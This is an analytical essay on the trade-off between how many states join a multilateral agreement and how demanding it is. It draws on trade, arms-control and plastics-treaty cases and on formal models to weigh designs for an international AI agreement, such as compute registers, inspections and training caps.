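# Breadth versus depth in multilateral agreements, and what it implies for AI

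## What breadth and depth mean, and why they matter for an AI agreement

Governments that want an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) must decide how many states to include. A few states could sign a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into their data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run AI models. Or some 190 states could sign a text of general principles. International relations scholars call the number of states that are party to an agreement its breadth. Its depth is how much it changes what those states do, compared with what they would have done without it. Many scholars hold that more of one means less of the other. If so, governments should not expect 190 states to accept inspections.

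Texts for both deep and broad AI agreements already exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. They are the first members of its governing council, and each checks compliance with its own means. The Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, is broad but shallow. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts that all of UNESCO's member states adopted it in 2021, despite strong opposition from Russia, Iran and others during the negotiations. It has no inspectors and is not legally binding. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was only an observer at the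 time.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) wrote in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that any central AI body would probably have to "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation".

### Depth, and why good compliance can mislead

Much of the later work on the trade-off starts from a definition by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* In principle, they wrote, an agreement is deep when it captures most of the gains that perfect cooperation on its subject would bring. Because perfect cooperation is hard to identify, they instead measured depth by how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that limits tariffs to 10 percent is fairly deep if its members would otherwise have charged 30 percent, but it has no depth if they would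 have charged 10 percent anyway.

Measuring depth requires estimating what states would have done without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation on the day of signature or a projection of the earlier trend as the baseline. The choice matters a great deal for AI because the computing power that goes into the largest models has grown year after year. A treaty that froze it at today's level would have no depth measured against the situation at signature, but a lot measured against the projected trend.

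Downs and colleagues needed the definition for an argument about compliance. Scholars they call the managerial school, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, had found that states mostly keep their treaty commitments even when nobody threatens to punish them, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues replied with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt music teaching in her district. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts the mistakes. The counts are low and about equal, although her district's orchestras rehearse 75 percent less. But she has not checked whether those orchestras switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose what their treaties require. They seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so a high compliance rate may show only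 that the treaty required little.

A small model in the same article links depth to enforcement. Two states begin with tariffs of 100 percent and consider equal cuts. Both gain if both cut, but each would gain more for a while by cheating, and this temptation grows faster than the benefits of the treaty as the cuts get larger. The prospect that the other state will respond by returning to high tariffs deters cheating. In the article's numerical example, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation is not enough for a cut of more than 37.19 percent. These figures are arbitrary, but the general pattern is that deeper agreements need heavier punishments, and past some depth no punishment of this kind is heavy enough.

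Arms control fits this reading reasonably well. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those under construction. The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. One Japanese cruiser, for example, exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

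The agreements from the end of the Cold War are harder to classify. The strategic arms reduction talks produced a 40 percent cut in the warheads they covered, with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues were inclined to accept this as deep cooperation, but they doubted the baseline, since the Soviet political system that had built the arsenal no longer existed. The doubt is fair, but it also exposes a weakness in the definition, because a critic can make almost any successful treaty look shallow by assuming that states would have done much the same without it.

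High compliance with an AI agreement is not enough to show that the agreement has had any effect. If a clause required companies to publish the safety reports they already publish, compliance would be complete from the first day without any company changing what it does.

### What the text requires, what states do, and how much ground it covers

An agreement's depth on paper can differ widely from its depth in practice. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) defines depth on paper (*de jure* depth) by what members agree to do or not do, and depth in practice (*de facto* depth) by how much the agreement promotes cooperation among them. Downs and colleagues judged depth by the treaty's own requirements, because those are the standard for judging compliance.

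The gap can be large even when states break no rule. Bearce and colleagues studied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) succeeded in 1995. GATT members accepted limits on tariffs for manufactured goods, then shifted some of their protection to other trade barriers and to undervalued currencies, which the rules did not forbid. Developers could get around an AI agreement in the same way. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would leave them free to use more to run it, which also improves results.

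Scope, the range of issues an agreement covers, is distinct from both breadth and depth. The UNESCO recommendation covers many subjects and requires little on any of them. A treaty that only opened data centres to inspection would be narrow in scope but very deep. Bearce and colleagues regard scope as closer to depth on paper, especially in trade. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) instead treats it as a separate choice. There is good reason to do so, because negotiators can widen a deal's scope to win consent to its harder parts. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

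### Who counts as a member

Breadth is easier to measure. It counts the states that have become parties to a treaty, which takes more than a signature. A government signs a treaty to end the negotiations and show that it agrees to the text. Ratification, which in many countries requires a vote of the legislature, then makes the treaty legally binding on that country. The treaty enters into force when it meets the conditions written into it, usually a minimum number of ratifications. The time from signature to entry into force varies widely. It was two months for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, twenty months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, by Cihon and colleagues' count, eight years for the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases.

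Koremenos and colleagues also distinguish the number of states with a stake in a problem, which is a given for negotiators, from an agreement's membership, which negotiators choose. This distinction matters for AI because every state may feel the effects of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), but only a handful have companies that can build them. Frontier AI is even more concentrated than oil or copper, which many countries produce but a few dominate.

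Koremenos and colleagues assume that states deliberately design institutions to serve their own goals, and they offer three conjectures about membership that may help negotiators choose between breadth and depth.

The first conjecture is that membership should be more restricted where members have more to gain by cheating. A large group is difficult to monitor and punish, and a small club can keep the benefits for those who contribute, if members can withhold them from others. The second is that membership should be more restricted where states are unsure of each other's intentions, because a state that means to cheat will stay away if the entry requirement is demanding enough. The third is that membership should be larger where states worry about how the gains will be divided, especially about a rival gaining more than they do. A larger membership dilutes the rivalry and gives negotiators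 more trades to offer.

A strict AI agreement would meet all three conditions at once. The rewards for secret cheating could be great, the United States and China do not trust each other's intentions, and each fears the other will come out ahead. The conjectures therefore give no single answer for AI. Koremenos and colleagues say that they derived none of the conjectures formally and that the conjectures need not all be consistent with one another. They also mention a practical reason to include more states, which is that those left outside may evade or undermine the rules.

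### Three claims that need different evidence

Writers on the trade-off often run together three claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

One claim is that agreements founded with more members start out shallower. In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) says the trade-off exists when excluding some state at the founding would have led the treaty to commit a given remaining member to more cooperation. The natural test is to compare many agreements at their founding and see whether the larger ones require less, with some allowance for how hard their subjects are. Bearce and colleagues report that the few comparisons of this kind have found little support for the claim, and that in one sample the larger agreements were deeper on paper. Gilligan's explanation is that the trade-off appears only when every member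 has to follow the same rule. He points out that GATT's founders invited states widely in 1947 and turned none away for being too protectionist.

A second claim is that an agreement gets shallower as it admits more members. Testing this requires following the same organisation over time, rather than comparing snapshots of different agreements. Bearce and colleagues did this for GATT and the WTO. In their main estimates, shared membership raised trade between two countries by less as the organisation grew. With a more restrictive statistical method, the pattern survives for the WTO but disappears for GATT. In a 1998 sequel, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had made the related claim that large organisations which started small tend to become deeper than those which started large. Testing that would require comparing the whole histories of different organisations.

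The remaining claim is that demanding terms keep states out, which reverses the direction of cause. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined whether stricter terms went with fewer ratifications across 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every state. The study's weakness is that it covers only treaties that were concluded, and the researchers concede that some of the hardest problems may never be negotiated, or that talks on them may fail.

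The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is another example of the orchestra problem. According to Cihon and colleagues, negotiators expected trouble in the United States Senate, so they chose a system of national pledges with few legal obligations, which the president could join without a Senate vote. A count of ratifications shows that the agreement is very broad, but not that negotiators gave up a stricter one. So even if studies find that strict terms don't deter states from joining, founders may still be giving up depth to gain members before the text is final.

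In 1996 Downs and colleagues suggested that many deep agreements might have few members because their founders left out the states most likely to break the rules. They said they did not know whether the trade-off between breadth and depth was real.

### Five obligations for AI

Whether the trade-off would constrain an AI agreement depends on what the agreement requires states to do. Training a frontier model means running a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months. The field's term for the chips and computing time is "compute". Training also takes large buildings and a great deal of electricity, so governments have something physical to declare, inspect or limit. The five obligations below are ordered from least to most intrusive.

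- Incident reporting. A government tells the others when an AI system has caused serious harm or nearly did. It decides for itself what to pass on.
- Sharing of safety tests. Developers test whether a model could, for instance, help someone carry out a cyberattack, and other governments get to see the results. These can reveal what a company's unreleased models are able to do.
- A register of large computing sites. Each state declares where its big data centres are, how much compute they hold and who owns them. Some of that capacity may serve the military or the intelligence services.
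- On-site inspection. Foreign or international inspectors enter the data centres to check the declarations, which brings them close to trade secrets and possibly to state secrets.
- A cap on training. States forbid their companies to use more than a set amount of compute on one model. Other states will want proof, so a cap probably brings registers and inspections with it.

The order follows Koremenos and colleagues' remark that collecting information is the least intrusive task states can give a central body. The International Monetary Fund already collects its members' balance-of-payments figures. Inspection goes further because outsiders enter the country to check for themselves, and a cap limits what a country may build.

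Depth differs from intrusiveness, however, and an obligation can be deeper for one state than for another. A government with no system for tracking AI incidents would have to create one to report them, which is a real change. The same government would give up almost nothing by accepting a cap if no company on its territory trains frontier models. A cap with 190 parties might therefore require only a few of them to change course.

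## How a single rule gets weaker as states are added

States want different things from an agreement, and a rule that binds them all equally has to suit enough of them to pass. Suppose that some states share a sea and negotiate one limit on how much each may discharge into it. We can number them by the limit each would choose for everybody, from state 1, which wants the lowest, to the last state, which would barely limit discharges. How much adding states weakens the limit depends on which states join and how the members decide.

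### One limit, chosen by vote

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom based their 1998 argument on a line of this kind, and Gilligan retells it with eleven states. If the eleven vote by simple majority, they adopt the limit that state 6 prefers, because states 6 to 11 would vote down a lower limit and states 1 to 6 would vote down a higher one. If only the first five states found the agreement, state 3 is in the middle and the limit is stricter. Adding the other six weakens the rule even though no state's preference has changed.

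When changing the limit takes more than a simple majority, several limits can last. If there are n states and a change requires a share z of the votes, it needs U votes, where U is the smallest whole number at or above zn. Say the states are numbered from the lowest preferred limit to the highest, and the current limit is the one state k prefers. The n − k states with higher numbers want to raise it, but they have too few votes if k is at least L = n − U + 1. The k − 1 states with lower numbers want to reduce it, but they have too few votes if k is at most U. So the members cannot overturn any limit between those preferred by states L and U.

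With 31 states and a two-thirds requirement, zn is 20.67, so U is 21 and L is 11. Any limit from state 11's choice to state 21's can last. If only the first 15 states had founded the agreement, U would be 10 and L would be 6, so every limit that could last among the 15 is stricter than any that could last among the 31. The order in which states join can also matter, because members keep the limit they already have if it is within the range. This is the basis of the case for admitting states gradually.

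Gilligan points out that in this model, states 1 and 2 could discharge more than before, up to state 3's limit, and still comply. This is harmless if the rule is only a ceiling, but some rules set an exact level. When the European Community adopted a common external tariff, some members had to raise their duties on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated.

Voting is also a poor description of how states make treaties. A state that loses a vote on a treaty can refuse to sign, whereas a district that loses a vote in a national legislature must still obey the law. Gilligan makes this objection, but he doesn't think that voting produces the trade-off. He describes a model by London, Slantchev and Stone in which nobody votes. A leading state asks every member to contribute the same percentage of its national income to some shared good. Small states will not give as large a share as big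 ones, so the leader may leave some of them out to keep the percentage up. Gilligan attributes the trade-off to the single rule, which is almost all the two models have in common.

### When every member can block

Treaty negotiators often work by consensus, which gives each participant a veto. In the formula, this makes z equal to 1, so U is n and L is 1. Any limit between the choices of the most and least ambitious members can last, because some member would object to any change. Once a rule exists, consensus protects it whether it is strict or lax. But the founders of a new agreement start with no rule, so the veto favours the states that least mind having none.

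In a simple example, five states each emit 100 units of a pollutant. If each could choose one limit that applied to every state, they would choose 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90. Each state considers a limit that is too low as bad as one that is too high by the same amount. Without an agreement, emissions stay at 100, which is 100 − u above the ideal of a state that prefers a limit of u. That state will therefore accept a limit up to 100 − u below its ideal, so the lowest limit it accepts is u − (100 − u), or 2u − 100.

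For the states that prefer 20, 30 and 40, this number is negative, so they would accept any limit. The state that prefers 60 accepts nothing below 20, and the state that prefers 90 accepts nothing below 80. The first four can therefore agree on a limit as low as 20, but adding the fifth raises the lowest acceptable limit to 80.

A strict limit in a small group could still leave the world with more pollution than a laxer limit in a larger group if the states outside emit enough, so total emissions matter as well as the limit. The first four states might also agree on a limit laxer than 20, but not one above 60, since all four prefer 60 to anything higher.

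| Agreement | Limit | Members emit | Outsiders emit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| All five, strictest possible | 80 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| First four, laxest they would choose | 60 | 240 | 100 | 340 |
| First four, strictest possible | 20 | 80 | 100 | 180 |

The small group does better in both respects here. Even at 20, the fifth state would have to more than triple its emissions, to 320, for the total to match what all five could achieve together.

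That result depends on the states being of equal size. Suppose the limit is a percentage of present emissions, and the fifth state emits S units while the others emit 100 each. A 20 percent limit on the four leaves total emissions of 80 + S, and an 80 percent limit on all five leaves 320 + 0.8S. The weaker agreement among all five therefore leaves lower total emissions once S passes 1,200, which is three times what the other four emit together. An AI agreement that left out the United States might come close to that ratio.

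Under consensus, adding states tends to weaken the rule even when the newcomers are much like the founders, because a larger group is more likely to contain a very reluctant state. The number of members has no effect by itself. If a sixth state that prefers 50 joined, the state that prefers 90 would still set the minimum. But if preferences were spread evenly at random between 0 and 100, the most reluctant of 5 states would prefer about 83 on average, and the group could go no lower than about 67. With 20 states the minimum would be about 90, and with 190 about 99. The median would stay near 50 throughout, so under majority voting the rule would weaken only if the newcomers were more reluctant than the founders.

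Downs and colleagues gave a real example in 1996, the Mediterranean states' plan to clean up their sea. They wrote that its members reached consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and that they created no way to enforce what was left. Other scholars have judged the plan more favorably, and we can't tell from one case what a smaller group would have agreed to.

### Did the world trade system weaken as it grew?

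The world trade system has decided by consensus for more than seventy years. Bagwell, Bown and Staiger (2016) note that GATT and the WTO completed eight rounds of negotiations, brought the average tariff on industrial goods below 4 percent and grew from 23 members to 161. These results seem to contradict the trade-off between breadth and depth, but the ninth round, which began in Doha in 2001, ran for 14 years without a result.

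Bearce and colleagues think that requiring consensus hurt both negotiation and enforcement under GATT. Any member could block new rules on the trade barriers that were replacing tariffs. When one member accused another of breaking the rules, a panel investigated, but its report took effect only if every member agreed, including the loser. Panels therefore wrote cautious reports. Even so, according to a study the researchers cite, offenders complied fully with only two-fifths of the rulings against them and ignored nearly a third.

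The Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994 and created the WTO, is hard to square with this argument because it produced much deeper rules with far more members than GATT had started with. Bearce and colleagues attribute this to pressure from the United States and the European Community. The two left the old GATT and joined the new organisation, which weakened other countries' vetoes, since a country that refused the new package stood to lose the trade terms it had enjoyed under the old one. In the five-state example, this is like making the outcome without an agreement worse. If rejection left the fifth state as badly off as a limit of 130 would, it would accept any limit down to 50 instead of 80.

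Under the World Trade Organization, the losing side can no longer block a panel report, but other decisions still require consensus. So any member can veto appointments to the appeals court, which needs three judges to hear a case. The United States did so repeatedly, and by December 2019 only one judge was left.

Bearce and colleagues used a gravity model to test whether growth made the two organisations less effective. This kind of model predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them, so researchers can then look for trade that those factors don't explain. The team used 681,086 yearly figures for one country's imports from another between 1948 and 2012. They controlled for anything constant about each pair of countries, and for anything about the importer or the exporter in a given year. They then estimated how much more two countries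 traded when both were members, and whether the extra trade changed with the number of members.

The effect on trade shrank as the GATT and the WTO each added members. In the published version of the study, Bearce and colleagues estimate the GATT effect at 0.19, or about 21 percent more trade, when the GATT had 10 members. By 1964, when it had about 60 members, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The WTO effect was 0.40, or about 49 percent more trade, in 1995, when the WTO had 98 members. The effect lost statistical significance near 148 members, which the WTO had reached by 2005.

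An effect can lose statistical significance without falling to zero, and the coefficients in the 2021 draft still imply a GATT effect of roughly 0.08 at 60 members. The draft estimates the rate of decline for GATT at −0.06 with a standard error of 0.05, so the decline could be chance. In a sample of GATT years alone, the decline is steeper and about twice its standard error. The WTO's decline is about three times its standard error.

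The draft's more restrictive method, Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, uses trade values rather than their logarithms, so it can include pairs of countries that don't trade with each other. This expands the sample to more than a million observations. With this method, GATT has no detectable effect on trade at any membership size, so the estimates don't show an effect that weakened as members joined. The WTO effect is significant only while the organisation has fewer than about 125 members, or 135 if the sample covers only the WTO years. The evidence for a trade-off is therefore much firmer for the WTO than for GATT.

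The study joined an older argument about whether GATT and the WTO had increased trade at all. Andrew Rose found in 2004 that they had made no significant difference. Judith Goldstein, Douglas Rivers and Michael Tomz replied that Rose had miscounted the participants, because colonies and newly independent states, for example, could have rights and duties under GATT without being formal members. When they counted these participants, they found a large effect on trade.

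When Bearce and colleagues reran the test on Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz's data, the GATT effect was 0.81 when GATT had the fewest participants, which means that trade more than doubled. The effect declined strongly as participants joined but remained statistically significant. The WTO effect disappeared at around 134 members. The dispute depended more on the controls than on who counts as a participant. Controlling for each importer's and exporter's circumstances in each year reduced the combined effect of the two organisations from 0.38 to 0.07, even with the wider count of participants. Both sides had also found that the effect declined from one negotiating round to the next, although neither had set out to explain the decline.

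The decline is fairly well established, but its cause is not. Late joiners may have differed from founders. If poorer countries joined later and opened their markets less, the average effect of membership would fall even if trade among the founders stayed as free as before. The controls account for how much each country trades in general, but not for how much membership changes its trade. Bearce and colleagues reply that entry terms became stricter over time, which should have made membership's effect larger for newcomers. That reply works well for the WTO but poorly for GATT, since Gilligan notes that many of GATT's later members were former colonies that got in almost automatically. Estimating the effect year by year for pairs of founders alone would help show whether the change in membership explains the decline.

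Governments may also have made the easy tariff cuts first and left the hard ones for later, in which case the gains would have slowed even without new members. The published version tests for this by letting the effects change with the organisations' age as well as their size. The decline with size then becomes stronger for GATT and weaker, but still significant, for the WTO. This gives some support to the size explanation, but age and size rose together for most of the period and are hard to separate. The WTO comparison is also difficult because few non-members were left by the 2000s.

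None of these tests compares different decision rules, because both organisations used consensus throughout. The argument that vetoes caused the decline rests on the history of blocked reports and stalled rounds, not on the trade figures. GATT was also never a pure single-rule agreement, because each member had its own list of tariff limits.

### Plastics

The talks on a plastic pollution treaty, which the United Nations Environment Assembly started in 2022, are a current example of nearly all states trying to reach consensus. According to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press report of December 2026, about 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of plastic production. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production and would rather deal with waste.

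The United Nations Environment Programme's *Draft rules of procedure for the work of the intergovernmental negotiating committee* (2024) would let two-thirds of the members present and voting decide when every effort at consensus has failed. But the committee, which is negotiating a plastics treaty, never adopted the rules. Saudi Arabia challenged the voting clause at the Paris session in 2023, with support from Iran, India, Brazil and China, according to Dawn's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* The session ended with a statement that if anyone invoked the clause, members would recall that they had not agreed on it. The states that expected to lose votes had used the lack of a settled procedure to keep their veto.

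Negotiators of the plastics treaty missed their deadline in Busan in 2024 and tried again in Geneva in August 2025. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025) describes how delegates from 183 states failed to agree on whether plastic production was within their mandate, or on who would pay. According to Down To Earth's *Consensus fails to unlock global plastic treaty negotiations in Geneva*, the chair's last draft would have let the treaty's members take later decisions by a three-quarters vote. That would have ended the veto on those decisions, but the draft itself needed consensus, which it did not get.

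The committee can vote on its chair, but it has made little progress on substance. In February 2026, after failing to agree on a candidate, members elected Julio Cordano of Chile as chair by secret ballot. OceanCare's *Plastics Treaty Negotiations* (2026) reports that he won 63 percent of the vote, which would not have been enough under the two-thirds clause. *India Seeks Plastic Pollution Consensus, Safeguards Development Rights* (2026) reports that at a meeting in Nairobi in June, India insisted on deciding by consensus and opposed any cap on the production of raw plastic.

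Cordano has since written a guide for negotiators, with optional wording that would exclude production, or only production levels, from the treaty. Environmental groups are furious. One of them, Ocean Conservancy, expects delegates to work from this text at the next round, in Nairobi in March 2027, according to its press statement *A Gut Punch*. If delegates accept the optional wording, the treaty will move towards the states that want least, much as in the five-state example.

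Ambitious states may prefer no treaty to a weak one, perhaps because they fear that a weak one would prevent further negotiation for years. The European Union, for example, has said it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste. If ambitious states refuse a weak treaty and reluctant states refuse a strong one, consensus can produce no treaty. The model excludes this outcome because it assumes that the keenest states accept any improvement on the status quo, so the members always reach some agreement, however weak.

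Voting might not save the production limits either. If all of the roughly 100 countries that want action on production voted for a cap, 51 votes against would still defeat it. Even if the cap passed, the large producers could decline to ratify.

### Agreements among some WTO members

Trade negotiators have had longer to look for ways around the veto and have found several. The most common is a preferential trade agreement, negotiated outside the WTO, in which two or more countries open their markets further to each other than to everyone else. WTO rules allow these agreements under certain conditions. In their main estimates, Bearce and colleagues put the average effect of such an agreement at 0.41, or about 50 percent more trade. That effect is almost six times the GATT's average and about three times the WTO's.

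They suggest that countries turned to these smaller deals because the WTO could no longer deepen. The usual complaint is that the smaller deals weakened the WTO, and both could be true. The comparison also depends on the choice of estimator, since the alternative one cuts the average effect of a preferential agreement to 0.17, and to almost nothing in the WTO years.

Other groups have stayed inside the WTO. Under its agreement on government procurement, the members that signed open public contracts to one another, and the rest have neither the duties nor the rights. But adding a new agreement of this type to the WTO's rulebook requires the consent of all members, including those that do not intend to join. More than 120 members supported an agreement on investment procedures, and they could write the text without the others' consent, but in 2024 India was among the members that refused to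 let the WTO adopt it.

The Information Technology Agreement of 1996 avoided this problem. Each participant promised to abolish its own tariffs on products such as computers and chips, and wrote the promise into its existing list of tariff limits. Outsiders didn't have to approve because they took on no obligations. In return, the participants had to extend the tariff cuts to every WTO member, including those that promised nothing. They accepted this only once enough countries had joined to cover about 90 percent of world trade in those products, which left few significant free riders.

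States that wanted to inspect each other's data centres could likewise sign their own treaty without anyone else's permission. Reluctant states could block it only if the group wanted an existing body that works by consensus to adopt the treaty or supply the inspectors.

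## How different obligations for different states can remove the trade-off

A reluctant state weakens the others' obligations only if everyone has to follow the same rule. Suppose four states want to clean up a shared sea and a fifth would rather not. The fifth state wants to keep its own discharges high, but it gains nothing when the other four discharge more, so relaxing their limits would not win its consent. The five could instead set strict limits for the four and a lax one for the fifth. If the lax limit is still below the fifth state's current discharges, all five can gain.

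In Gilligan's formal model of this point, bringing in a reluctant state never requires the invited states to do less, and it often lets negotiators ask more of them.

### A separate offer for each state

Each state in the model prefers to emit some amount of pollution, z, and would like the others to emit none. Its loss is the square of the gap between its actual and preferred emissions, plus the squares of all the other states' emissions. Without a treaty, every state emits its preferred amount, because cutting would increase its own loss and benefit only the others, even though they would all be better off if they all cut.

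Negotiations begin with one state chosen at random as the proposer. The proposer names the states it wants as members and offers each its own limit, c. If all of them accept, the treaty takes effect. If any of them refuses, there is no treaty for one period, and a proposer is again chosen at random. The proposer wants the others to cut as much as possible while it cuts little, but its offers must meet two conditions.

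Under the participation condition, each invited state must do at least as well by signing as by refusing. If it refuses, pollution goes uncontrolled for one more period, and the state then has some chance of becoming the proposer and writing better terms for itself.

The compliance condition is that no member can gain by signing and then cheating. If a member exceeds its limit, the others punish it by going back to their preferred emissions for a set number of periods. They hurt one another in the process, because they can't pollute only the cheater's water. State i keeps to its limit if

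(zᵢ − cᵢ)² ≤ ρ × Σ(zⱼ² − cⱼ²), where the sum runs over the other members.

The left side is what state i would save in one period by ignoring its limit. The sum on the right is what the state gains from the other members' cuts. The factor ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when punishments last longer and when states care more about the future.

The proposer offers each state just enough to meet whichever condition is harder to satisfy. A state that prefers high emissions gets a laxer limit because it suffers less without a treaty and so has less reason to sign.

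Suppose the proposer has worked out the best treaty it can get from a small group, and one more state then agrees to cut its emissions a little. The existing members gain from the cleaner water, so each now gets more than it needs to sign. The proposer does better to ask them for deeper cuts than to raise its own emissions until they are only just willing to sign. When state 2 cuts further, states 3 and 4 benefit too and become willing to cut further themselves. Each extra cut costs more than the one before, so the proposer eventually stops asking and uses what is left of the members' extra gain to emit a little more itself.

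### The five-state example

In Gilligan's example, four states each prefer to emit 1 unit, and a reluctant fifth prefers to emit 2. State 1 proposes the treaty. Gilligan compares a treaty among all five states with one among only the first four, assuming those four have somehow committed to excluding the fifth.

In his published figures, states 2, 3 and 4 each cut their pollution to 0.11 when the fifth state is a member, but only to 0.333 when it isn't. Total pollution is 2.18 with the fifth state and 3.47 without it. In calculating these figures, he mistakenly left out a 1 that appears in the denominators of his formulas. The table gives both the published and the corrected figures.

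| Treaty | State 1 | States 2, 3 and 4, each | State 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| First four, as published | 0.465 | 0.333 | 2 | 3.47 |
| All five, as published | 0.514 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |
| First four, corrected | 0.32 | 0.23 | 2 | 3.00 |
| All five, corrected | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 1.44 |

The correction strengthens his conclusion and makes the participation condition hold exactly. With all five states in the treaty, an ordinary state that accepts loses 1.77 per period. If it refuses, it can expect the same average loss, counting the period without a treaty, when it loses 7, and its one-in-five chance of being the next proposer. With the published levels, the two losses aren't equal.

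States 2, 3 and 4 cut more in the larger treaty but are still much better off, since their loss would be 4.80 in the smaller one. They would never choose to exclude the fifth state, so Gilligan has to assume that some outside device commits them to excluding it.

State 1 is an exception to the result. Its emissions are slightly higher in the larger treaty, and Gilligan's proof covers only the states that receive offers, whereas State 1 makes them. Total pollution still falls, but by his definition the proposer faces a small trade-off. This could matter for AI if the United States, which has most of the leading developers, drafts the treaty.

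### What the result depends on

A treaty in the model takes effect only if every invited state accepts it, so the fifth state can't stay out while the others go ahead. It would do better outside, because it loses 1.38 in the five-state treaty and only 0.26 if the other four cut without it. Gilligan calls the unanimity requirement a limitation, and he did not model how states choose the number of ratifications a real treaty needs.

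If the four could go ahead alone, the fifth state would reject the offer in the table. The four could still win it over, but only on very lopsided terms. If they stopped polluting altogether, the fifth would be slightly better off cutting to 1.5 than staying out. The four would gain too, since each would have a loss of 3.25, compared with more than 4.6 in a treaty of their own. So attracting the reluctant state still requires the others to do more. But the prediction that everyone will join no longer holds, and each of the four would also be tempted to leave.

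The punishments work only if members notice cheating. In the corrected example, if members always notice, one period of punishment is enough to deter every state. With punishments that short, the others would have to catch the fifth state, which is the most tempted, about 48 percent of the time it cheats, compared with 17 percent for states 2, 3 and 4. Longer punishments can make up for poorer detection. The larger treaty remains the deeper one as long as detection doesn't get worse when members join. If each new member makes the rest harder to watch, adding states could weaken the treaty even though each state has its own limit.

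Governments also have to accept unequal terms. In the corrected example, states 2, 3 and 4 each cut pollution by 93 percent, state 1 by 66 percent and the fifth state by 56 percent. Voters in the first four may ask why the worst polluter got the easiest deal. If they insist on one limit for all, the trade-off can return. The first four states would choose a common limit of 0.2 for all five, and the fifth would choose 0.4. In a treaty of their own, the four would choose 0.25, so any compromise above that would have them cut less than they would without the fifth state. Total pollution would still be lower than under the four-state treaty.

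If the fifth state were even more reluctant and preferred to emit 3 units, every common limit would leave it worse off than no treaty. Separate limits of 0.8 units for the other four and 2 for the fifth would leave all five better off.

Some rules can't vary from state to state. Members of a monetary union, for example, share one currency, and Gilligan accepts that the trade-off applies there. He mentions the debate in Europe over letting a hard core of states go first.

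Some AI obligations are easier to vary between states than others. A treaty could require incident reports from every member and inspections only where there are large data centres. A cap on training is harder to vary. In the pollution model, each state's pollution causes only part of the damage, so a lax limit for one state loses only part of the benefit. But if a training cap is meant to stop anyone from building a particular kind of dangerous AI model, one state with a lax cap could build it, and stricter caps elsewhere would not make up for that.

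### The cost of tailoring

In Gilligan's model, the proposer can write every offer at no cost and knows exactly what each state will accept. Thompson and Verdier drop both assumptions in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. In their model, a founding state pays others to reduce a harmful activity. It can offer every state the same deal or negotiate with each one separately.

A common deal has to be generous enough for the state with the highest costs, so the others get more than they need. Thompson and Verdier call this excess the member surplus. Separate deals avoid it, but the founder has to negotiate and police each one.

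Suppose five states would join for payments of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and each deal costs 5 to arrange. A common deal costs 105, because the founder must pay all five states 20 and arrange one deal. Five separate deals cost 55. The cheapest way to include everyone is to offer the first four states a common deal at 4 and the last state a separate one, which costs 46 in total. Leaving out the last state reduces the cost to 21, so the founder will include it only if its membership is worth more than 25.

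Exclusion should therefore be most common where states' costs differ widely and deals are costly to arrange. Thompson and Verdier also conclude that deep agreements tend to be narrow, which seems to contradict Gilligan, but the two models assume different ways of securing cooperation. In Gilligan's model, states secure it by making cuts of their own, which benefit all the others at once. In Thompson and Verdier's, the founder compensates each member separately, so a new member that needs a lot of compensation may not be worth including. An AI agreement could work either way. If states limited their own training runs, those limits would benefit all the other members at once, but if the United States won members over with access to advanced chips, it would have to give up something for each additional member.

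Foreign investment shows how much separate deals can achieve when they are easy to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier count more than 2,700 investor-protection treaties between pairs of countries, and 176 countries have at least one. Most start from a standard text, which governments then adjust. Their *Multi-Lateralisms* (2010), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the investment rules seem no weaker than the trade rules, although there is no worldwide investment treaty.

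Human rights treaties, by contrast, set the same duties for every member, and most have over 100 members. But abuses in one country do little direct harm to other countries, so the founding democracies have been unwilling to pay much for deeper commitments. These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it, since the researchers chose them and rated the costs themselves.

Tailoring becomes much harder when states can hide their costs. In the example with five states, each would claim to need 20. The founder would then pay 125 for five separate deals, more than it would pay for a common deal. Thompson and Verdier expect the founder to give up on tailoring and make every state the same offer, which those with higher costs will refuse.

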